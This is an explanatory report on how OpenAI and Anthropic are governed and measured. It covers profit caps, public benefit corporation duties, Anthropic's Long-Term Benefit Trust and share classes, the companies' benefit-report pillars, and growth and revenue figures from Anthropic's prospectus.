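# How profit-capped and mission-bound AI companies measure their performance, including safety

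## What profit caps and public benefit charters require

Some of the leading developers of artificial intelligence have bound themselves to a purpose besides making money for their owners. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later took investors' money under contracts that limited how much each investor could earn. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to the benefit of humanity, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026. Directors, trustees, investors and regulators who have to judge such a company need to know what it promised and who can hold it to that promise, as well as what its accounts show.

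A profit cap is a contractual limit on what an investor can receive, usually a multiple of the sum invested, with the excess going to a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI first used a profit cap and then adopted the PBC form. Anthropic is a PBC with an unusual division of voting power.

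### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI (2019) announced its "capped-profit" structure, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff and that no existing legal form let it raise such sums while still serving its mission. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which investors and employees held stakes, and gave the nonprofit's board control of it. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of mission, came before their returns. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as those about payouts.

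The cap limited an investor's total return to a fixed multiple of the amount invested, and the nonprofit received anything above that. OpenAI set the cap at 100 times for its first round of investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. If it grew to only $400 million, the investor would keep all of it because the stake was below the cap.

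A profit cap set far above the likely returns does little to change what investors want from the company. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch used the same $10 million example, reported the worry that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. Suppose, using invented odds, that the $10 million has a 60 percent chance of ending up worthless, a 30 percent chance of becoming $50 million, a 9 percent chance of becoming $500 million and a 1 percent chance of becoming $3 billion. Without a cap, the expected return is $90 million. A 100-fold cap lowers it to $70 million and a tenfold cap to $25 million. Under the 100-fold cap, the nonprofit has only a 1 percent chance of receiving anything, and in every other outcome the investor has the same interests as an ordinary shareholder.

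OpenAI answered that the cap was meant for the unlikely case in which returns exceeded it. The company aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and expected that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors. On that view, it didn't matter much that the cap would have no effect otherwise.

The 100-fold cap did not apply to all of OpenAI's investors. The company negotiated caps investor by investor, and the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as putting the cap in "single digits" by 2021. Microsoft's terms, disclosed in the 2026 trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, are consistent with that. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Microsoft had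 invested $13 billion against a "target redemption amount", in effect its cap, of $92 billion, or about seven times its investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also gives the $92 billion target. At least one early investor did have a 100-fold cap. The University of Michigan invested $20 million with a target of $2 billion, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*.

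Microsoft's cap was also set to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, on top of inflation adjustments, until Microsoft had received its target. Before those adjustments, a $92 billion cap would grow to $191 billion after four years and about $570 billion after ten. A stake worth less than the cap would never reach it if the stake grew by less than 20 percent a year, so the cap would have constrained Microsoft only if OpenAI kept growing very fast or paid its investors early.

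### The 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped its profit cap and, as Fortune (2025) reported, converted its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary equity, and GeekWire noted that the caps on Microsoft's returns disappeared. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent of the company and the Foundation received 26 percent. In a statement quoted by Sherwood News, Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

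Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, told the court that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every target in full. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion of that, about 2 percent, but it was entitled to everything above $275 billion. The table compares that arrangement with a 26 percent stake, assuming that OpenAI pays out its whole value at once, that the caps stay at their 2023 level and that no new investors join.

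| Total value paid out | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $583 billion | $222 billion |

The equity is worth more to the nonprofit than the old caps when OpenAI is valued below about $363 billion, and the old caps are worth more above that. Raising every investor's target by 20 percent a year would have moved that threshold to roughly $750 billion after four years, so the table overstates the old arrangement's value to the nonprofit at higher valuations. Even so, the caps had begun to matter by the time the parties removed them, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion.

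In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues against the exchange. He cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the old caps added up to about $272 billion, close to Schizer's figure. He also quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used an economist's assumptions about the worth of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. At that value, the old caps would have left the nonprofit more than $30 trillion, compared with about $8 trillion from a 26 percent stake. OpenAI's defenders give more weight to certainty. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, testified that the new company can attract a broader range of investment and that this makes the mission likelier to succeed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company's return could as easily have been zero. The trial did not settle the matter,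 because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case.

The Foundation's power comes from the 2025 restructuring, since a quarter of the equity would not by itself give it control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring, which leaves the nonprofit's board in charge of both the nonprofit and the PBC. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff objected that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, and he asked which of the two really controls the other. The question is fair, because for the Foundation to act as a check, these directors would have to overrule a board they sit on.

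OpenAI remains private. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that it filed confidential paperwork for a share listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion. Reports of the trial still put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent. But OpenAI's witnesses valued the Foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion, or about 23 percent of $852 billion, so newer investors may have diluted it.

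In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that his reason was work on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Safety may well have been the reason for the delay, but an outsider cannot tell from the decision alone, because weak demand for the shares would have led to the same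 decision.

### The duty to balance

With the cap gone, OpenAI has the same legal form as Anthropic, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, lists what the directors of a Delaware PBC must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the "long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026) compared the company's incorporation documents and found that in the 2021 version the company promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

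The argument for widening the directors' duties this way comes from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on someone who never agreed to it, as when a factory pollutes a river. The general public can't bargain with a company over price as customers and suppliers can, so the harm it suffers need not appear in the company's profit. When Anthropic introduced its governance structure, it argued that AI may produce externalities of unprecedented size, from threats to national security to large gains in health, and that laws and social norms have not caught up. If so, profit is a poor guide to whether an AI company does good, especially when the stakes are highest. Anthropic added that it sees no conflict between public benefit and commercial success in most day-to-day decisions, and that it designed its structure for rare and extreme events.

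The duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight each one gets. Suppose a company can release a new model now or spend three more months testing it. The delay would cost $500 million in profit and cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. A director who puts the damage from such an accident at $10 billion values the lower risk at $100 million and votes to release. A director who puts the damage at $100 billion values it at $1 billion and votes to wait. Both have balanced profit against the public interest. Anthropic's list of the three interests does not specify which damage figure directors should use, or require them to use one at all.

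A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report on the benefit it has promised, but Anthropic has observed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. The PBC form legally allows a board to put the public first on some occasions, but gives the public no way to hold the board accountable if it never does.

### Anthropic's Trust and share classes

Anthropic tried to fill this gap by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the company's board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the original design, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Trustees serve one-year terms, pick their own successors after consulting the company, and receive advance notice of certain major actions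 by the board.

The listing added a second centre of power. Anthropic's prospectus sets out five classes of common stock, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they work together.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
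| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |

Anthropic's share structure separates financial stakes almost entirely from control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and they can do so without losing any votes because their voting power comes from the Class F share. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote. Its share classes therefore limit investors' influence over decisions, whereas OpenAI's cap limited their earnings.

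The Trust and the founders limit each other's power. The Trust elects most of the directors but has no vote on the other matters that go to stockholders. The founders decide those matters and elect the remaining directors. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, so the public in effect decides. The founders' voting power lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days, while the Trust's has no expiry date.

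How strong a check the Trust provides is open to dispute. The original design contained a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, after which the Trust takes over. So for now, the Trust's protection for the public depends on the founders and staff sharing its aims.

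Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership partly supports his view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The four in office in October 2026, when one seat was empty, were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They are used to weighing evidence and risk, but they will depend on others for a technical view of how dangerous a model is.

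### What is left to measure

A profit cap is a threshold in dollars, so an accountant can check whether an investor has passed it. The "long-term benefit of humanity" has no unit or threshold. Profit is no longer the only test of a PBC board's work, but the law specifies no other unit of measurement, so the company or its critics must supply one.

The candidate measures fall into two groups. Input measures record what a company puts toward an aim, such as money, staff or compute (the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models). Outcome measures record what results, such as harm caused or avoided. For example, the number of safety staff at a developer is an input, and the number of users who get dangerous help from its models each year is an outcome. Doubling the staff from 50 to 100 may do nothing to reduce the number of such users, and a fall in that number from 20 to 10 may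 come from a change in who uses the product.

OpenAI's Foundation shows how much a charity's resources can differ from what it does with them. Its stake, worth nearly $200 billion, makes it one of the richest charities in the world, and OpenAI and Microsoft have both cited this as a success of their partnership. Yet until recently, as Luciano-Adams reported, the Foundation had no full-time employees and had made few grants. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The size of that fund is also an input and doesn't measure what the money will do.

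Companies and their critics like input measures because they are quick to count and come in familiar units. The outcomes that matter most to a mission like Anthropic's are slow or rare, and some, such as avoiding a catastrophe, leave nothing to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with part of this difficulty by having people judge what they could not measure. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contains terms that depend on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, for which no agreed test exists, so the two companies arranged for independent experts to verify any declaration that it has. Anthropic left the judgement of its mission to trustees. Their original agreement let them request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company could withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

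## Turning a mission into objectives that can be checked

People can judge a mission more fairly if someone has written down in advance what success would look like. In a Delaware PBC, that job falls to the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement has to contain:

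- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress;
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
- an assessment of how well the company did.

A company that makes glasses might have a charter that promises better sight for schoolchildren. Its board might aim to provide glasses to every pupil in one district who needs them, and measure the share of those pupils who have them. If the share rose from 40 to 70 percent in two years, the board would report that figure and conclude that the company had closed half the gap to its goal.

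The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The statute doesn't require it to use numbers or to keep the same standards from one statement to the next, and the statement only has to go to stockholders every other year. A PBC may choose to commit itself in its charter or bylaws to report more often, publish the statement, or use an outside body's standard or certification.

Enforcement is also light. A PBC's directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. When they weigh profit against the mission, they meet their duty to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Stockholders can sue over this balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent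 is worth $20 billion, so without the $2 million alternative only the very largest funds could sue. Missing an objective would not by itself prove a breach, but a board that never collected the figures its own standards required would have trouble showing that its decisions were informed.

### From inputs to impact

Evaluators of charities and aid programmes sort measures along a results chain of inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. Activities are the work itself, and outputs are what it directly produces. Outcomes are the changes that follow for the people concerned. Impact is lasting change in their lives and in society, beyond what would have happened anyway.

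A project in Burkina Faso shows how the chain works. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, describes it in her foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). A team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, asked Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The team's time and the computing were inputs, converting the registers was the activity, and the dashboards were the output. The dashboards revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases and a gap in maternity care. Of over 6,000 women who attended prenatal appointments, only 1,762 (less than 30 percent) had a health worker with them at the birth.

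Those facts are useful, but they describe the health problem rather than any effect of Claude on it. An outcome would be a rise in the share of women who give birth with a health worker present, and an impact would be fewer deaths among mothers and babies. The team is still looking into the discrepancy. If some of the women gave birth at clinics whose registers nobody had converted, better records would raise the share even if no mother received better care.

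Measures near the end of the chain are closer to a company's mission, but changes in them are harder to attribute to that company because many other people's decisions also affect them.

### Anthropic's five pillars

Anthropic says it will publish its *Public Benefit Report* every year, twice as often as the law requires, and it has made the report public though it could have sent it only to stockholders. The company divides its charter into five "pillars" on the report's web page. Each pillar describes the world as Anthropic wants it to be, with no target, baseline or date.

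The table pairs each pillar with some of the evidence that Anthropic's leaders have offered on its subject. The evidence comes from the foreword, Anthropic's announcement of its charitable fund, and a list of commercially costly decisions that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published in October 2026 in reply to a critic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list and reprints the reply.

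| Pillar | Evidence offered | Place on the results chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Strong safeguards against biological misuse; more than 33,000 serious security flaws found in widely used software | Activity; output |
| 2. Safe practice is universal and backed by law | A "key role" in SB 53, a California AI safety law | Activity |
| 3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Support for export controls; no sales to companies based in China | Activity |
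| 4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | New protein designs; faster reports on an Ebola outbreak | Output |
| 5. Everyone shares AI's benefits | A survey of 81,000 users in 159 countries; 5 percent of Anthropic's shares for a charitable fund | Activity; input |

Pillar 1 depends on the word "solved", and experts disagree about how far away a solution is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, but he writes that things look "rather grim for everyone" to someone who believes the problems are well beyond those methods. Both people could accept every fact Anthropic reports and still disagree about how much progress it has made.

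The count of security flaws found doesn't measure how many were fixed, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Of the 33,000 flaws, 3,300 would remain if the software's maintainers repaired 90 percent, but 29,700 would remain if they repaired only 10 percent, and anyone who stole the list could exploit them. The share of flaws repaired within a set period, such as 90 days, would be a better measure, and an outsider could check it for open-source code.

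Under pillar 2, Dario Amodei cites SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. He says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular. The law is a real outcome, but many people worked on it, and nobody can observe what California would have passed without Anthropic. But the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Amodei was answering, pointed to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. An indicator that counted only enacted laws would omit the draft.

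Pillar 3 interprets the charter's phrase about humanity to mean that democracies should lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace. Many people would agree, but the charter doesn't require that reading, and many of the people it is meant to benefit live outside democracies. An analyst could measure the lead in months between the best models on each side, but public service and peace have no such measure. A government could also extend its lead while using AI in ways that conflict with the pillar. Amodei's list includes both Anthropic's support for export controls, which favour the United States, and its clash with the US Department of War.

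The foreword gives some proper comparisons for pillar 4. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a full day. Claude also designed protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target as many medicines do, and a specialist usually needs weeks or months per target. Both results are time savings, and their value to patients depends on whether health workers reached the sick sooner and whether any of the proteins becomes a drug.

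Daniela Amodei writes that AI's benefits are "already starting to arrive", but her brother, Dario Amodei, has set a more demanding standard. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he said "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He said that an advertisement about curing cancer would persuade nobody but "actually curing cancer" would, which is an outcome measure.

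The survey under pillar 5 asked Claude's users what they wanted from AI. It shows that Claude has users in at least 159 countries, but it left out people who can't afford Claude or have no internet connection, and they matter most to a pillar about sharing. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, which is an input rather than an outcome.

The Public Benefit Fund can grow beyond its first 5 percent of the shares, which needed stockholders' approval. Under the formula in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company may add a further 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in its value above a baseline. This can be read in two ways. If the company reaches three times the baseline, the fund could grow to 9 percent if each increase builds on the last (with steps at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline), or 13 percent if each step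 is half of the original baseline (1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times). The board also has discretion over every addition, so an investor or a charity can count on only the first 5 percent.

Anthropic says that most of its work for the mission happens inside the company and also has commercial value. It gives its nonprofit discounts as an example. If a charity pays $60,000 for a service with a list price of $100,000, the company could report a gift of $40,000. But if the charity would otherwise have bought nothing, the company also gained a paying customer through the discount. A company that counts discounts in its benefit report should therefore state what they cost it, as well as the list price.

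### Rewriting a pillar

Pillar 2 is a good candidate for rewriting as a checkable objective because outsiders can see much of what it describes. The rewrite needs a list of the developers meant by "AI developers everywhere" and a test for "safe" practices, and somebody other than Anthropic should be able to apply both. The table follows the four parts of the Delaware statement, and all its numbers are invented.

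| Part of the statement | What the board would write |
| --- | --- |
| Objective | By December 31, 2028, at least eight of the ten developers with the most capable models will follow three basic safety practices. On December 31, 2026, three did. |
| Standard | A developer passes if it publishes a frontier safety policy (its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks), publishes a risk report (its argument, with evidence, about how much severe risk its models pose), and lets an outside evaluator confirm that it kept to its policy. A research institute fixes the list of ten at the start and does the counting. |
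| Facts | At the end of 2028, six developers pass. Two more publish both documents but refuse outside evaluation. The other two publish neither. |
| Assessment | Anthropic missed the target. The number of developers that pass has doubled, which closes three-fifths of the gap. |

The indicator is the number of developers that pass, with a baseline of three, a target of eight and a deadline two years away. The standard matters as much as the target. If the board had asked only for published documents, eight developers would have passed and Anthropic would have reported a success on the same facts. Fixing the list at the start also matters, because otherwise a newcomer that fails could push a company that passes out of the top ten and lower the count, even though no developer had changed its behaviour.

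The second half of the pillar, about law, needs its own indicator, such as the number of the ten developers that would face a penalty for dropping any of the three practices. The first count doesn't distinguish voluntary practices from compulsory ones, and the difference appears only when a developer finds a practice inconvenient.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that the company already sets some checkable technical safety goals, each with a standard for comparison and a target date.

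### How far along the chain to measure

Anthropic is only one of the ten developers in that example, so it could do everything right and still miss the target. Daniela Amodei similarly writes in the foreword that the company directly controls outcomes in some areas, but in others can succeed only by partnering with people, organisations and governments.

*What Impact?* (2014), an article by Alnoor Ebrahim and V. Kasturi Rangan, examines how charities and social enterprises should measure their performance. Funders were pressing these organisations to prove their long-term impact. Ebrahim and Rangan argued that many of them should not try, and that an organisation should measure only those steps between its work and its long-term impact over which it has reasonable control. How far it should measure depends on how well people understand the link between its work and the result, and on how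 much of the necessary work it does itself. A relief agency that hands out food in an emergency can count the people it feeds, because nobody doubts that food keeps people alive. A group that campaigns for a new law is one influence among dozens, so it does better to track its own work and the signs that others are taking up its ideas. Ebrahim and Rangan would leave the measurement of change across a whole society mainly to funders, who can compare many organisations at once.

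By this reasoning, Anthropic should measure outcomes for its own models, such as the harm people do with them, because it decides how to train them and when to release them. On pillar 2, its position is similar to the campaign group's. Under pillar 4, governments and statistical agencies should measure the prosperity of "every person", and Anthropic could measure only what its own projects achieve.

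Dario Amodei's defence of building frontier models at all makes it hard to let Anthropic off so lightly on pillar 2. He argues that Anthropic starts a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, which raises the bar for the whole industry, and that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. If he is right, safer behaviour by rivals is a large part of what the public gets in exchange for the risk Anthropic takes, and Anthropic can't tell whether the exchange was a good one without knowing whether its rivals have become safer.

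A reasonable compromise is to measure influence in both directions. Anthropic could list the safety practices it adopted first and note which rivals took them up, and when. It would also have to list the commitments it weakened. Calvin says the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If rivals then loosened their own policies, that would be evidence of influence too. Timing alone can't prove that one company copied another, but outsiders could at least dispute the list.

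### OpenAI's Charter and the profit test for AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter states its mission as ensuring that AGI, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for doing so. People will disagree about the odds, but they can argue about a specific probability over a specific period. The Charter has no similarly definite test for whether AGI has benefited everyone.

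OpenAI's for-profit arm became a PBC in October 2025, so on a plain reading of the Delaware statute, its first benefit statement is due by October 2027. It has to send the statement only to its stockholders. The figure OpenAI emphasized most when it restructured was, like Anthropic's fund, an input. Its Foundation pledged to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

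The most exact measure that OpenAI has attached to any part of its mission was a profit figure. In December 2024, *The Information* reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems capable of generating the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a practical reason to define AGI with a number. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. Without a numerical threshold, the board could have cut off OpenAI's largest investor at will. The number came from the profit cap, so in effect the agreement protected Microsoft's access until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

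As a measure of AGI, though, profit can be wrong in both directions. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a popular chatbot that falls well short of the Charter's definition. Another could build a system that outperforms people at most work but earn far less, because competitors match it and prices collapse, or because the company gives it away. A developer whose mission is to benefit everyone might have good reasons to give it away. The reported test also concerned what a system was capable of earning, so although the threshold looked objective, someone would still have had to use considerable judgement to forecast the system's profits.

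In October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement with the panel of independent experts that must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI, while its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. The panel can consider the Charter's definition of AGI, which a profit figure can't capture. But when the companies announced the panel, they didn't name its members or describe the test it would use, so outsiders couldn't predict or check its verdict.

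OpenAI's own research has come closer to testing the definition directly. In September 2025 it published GDPval, a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The results help show whether AI can "outperform humans" at valuable work, but the tasks come with clear instructions, so they test little of the autonomy the definition also requires. GDPval also doesn't measure who benefits. OpenAI's financial and technical measures have tracked the arrival of AGI much more precisely than its benefit to humanity, the part of the mission that a PBC's directors have to weigh against profit.

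### Who chooses the yardstick

Anthropic's pillars and OpenAI's definitions of AGI share a problem because each company wrote, or helped to write, the standard for judging its own performance. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published shortly before the listing, found experts worried that Anthropic's governance left it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described a Silicon Valley "bubble" whose members sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. She said that someone immersed in it might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit, so her worry applies to honest companies as much as to cynical ones.

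Some goals are beyond one company's control, which is why Anthropic can't promise that its rivals will behave well. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic alone should decide how to measure their behavior.

Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He said Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the quality of public debate against the price. They would have been in a stronger position if they had already defined that quality and said how they would know it was getting worse.

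Dario Amodei's list can be read as an answer to Kreps, since he chose decisions that cost Anthropic money. A decision's cost is good evidence of sincerity, but it is an input measure, and a company can make an expensive mistake. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. Calvin compiled nine items that point the other way, including deals for $500 billion in compute. Neither list was based on criteria fixed beforehand, so each man could choose the events that suited his case. Objectives set at the start of a year would give both less room to choose.

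The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's benefit report, is best placed to insist on that. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their opinion is more credible than management's. But under Delaware law the board sets the objectives and standards, and the Trust has less control over the board than its power to elect a majority suggests. Ortutay explains that the Trust elects three of the seven directors directly and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but that director can take office only with the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Gadinis pointed out that trustees who disagree with the board can't make its everyday decisions for it. They would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

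He put more hope in the questions that investors and the public ask of a listed company, which he thought could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure. They have few precedents to guide them. The PBCs already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and no comparable company has had to report on a goal as broad as benefiting humanity.

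Under an outside standard, the company would not choose its own measures. The best-known standard comes from B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies businesses as "B Corps". The certificate is private and separate from the legal form, so a PBC need not be a B Corp. For years B Lab used a questionnaire called the B Impact Assessment, which covered governance, workers, community, environment and customers. A company needed 80 points out of a possible 200, and B Lab checked its answers. The assessment was a weighted scorecard, so strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. In an invented example, a company that scored 35 points for workers, 25 for community, 15 for environment, 10 for governance and none for customers would pass with 85.

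In 2025 B Lab published new standards that replace the points total with minimum requirements in each of seven topics, including climate, human rights, fair work and dealings with government. A certified company can no longer offset a failure in one topic with a good score in another. The change suits a mission in which a single severe failure could outweigh everything else, but the topics are meant for businesses in general. An AI developer could meet the requirements in all seven and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. An AI company that wanted outsiders to certify its mission, as Delaware law allows, would need a standard that covers what its models can do.

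## Measuring growth, margin and spending

US accounting rules define revenue and net loss, so a company can't redefine them when the results are awkward. AI companies often prefer to quote other figures, such as run-rate revenue and adjusted operating margin, which they define themselves. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public, so readers can compare its preferred figures with the official ones. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added figures for the third quarter, July to September 2026, to the prospectus.

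### Three measures of growth

Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year, so a company with $5 billion in revenue last month has a run rate of $60 billion. Analysts also calculate it by multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four. Trailing twelve-month revenue is the company's total revenue over its last four quarters.

The research firm Sacra gives figures for growth, margin and spending in its company profile, *Anthropic*. Anthropic earned $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third. Subtracting the $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025 from that year's total of $4.585 billion gives $2.040 billion for the last quarter. Anthropic left its October run rate blank in the November 2 amendment, as Luis Rijo observed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term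 compute* (2026), so the table uses Sacra's estimate.

| Measure | Calculation (billions of dollars) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing twelve-month revenue | 2.040 + 4.731 + 11.555 + 16.956 | $35.3 billion |
| Third quarter times four | 16.956 × 4 | $67.8 billion |
| Run-rate revenue, end of October | Sacra's estimate | $80 billion |

Both figures come from the same accounts, but the second is 1.9 times the first, entirely because revenue is growing. If revenue were steady, the two would be equal, and if it grew 10 percent every quarter, they would differ by about 15 percent. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, so its trailing total still includes a quarter when revenue was about an eighth of its current level.

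Trailing revenue is the right figure to compare with a year's costs, but it understates the current size of a company growing this fast. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four corrects for that but assumes the quarter was typical. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter. If they do, the $67.8 billion figure is a little low even without further growth.

A run rate is more up to date but less reliable. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes it as a forward-looking projection, and how far it can be trusted depends on how much customers have committed to spend. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can cut back without cancelling anything. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in remaining contracted revenue, about a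 sixth of the $80 billion run rate.

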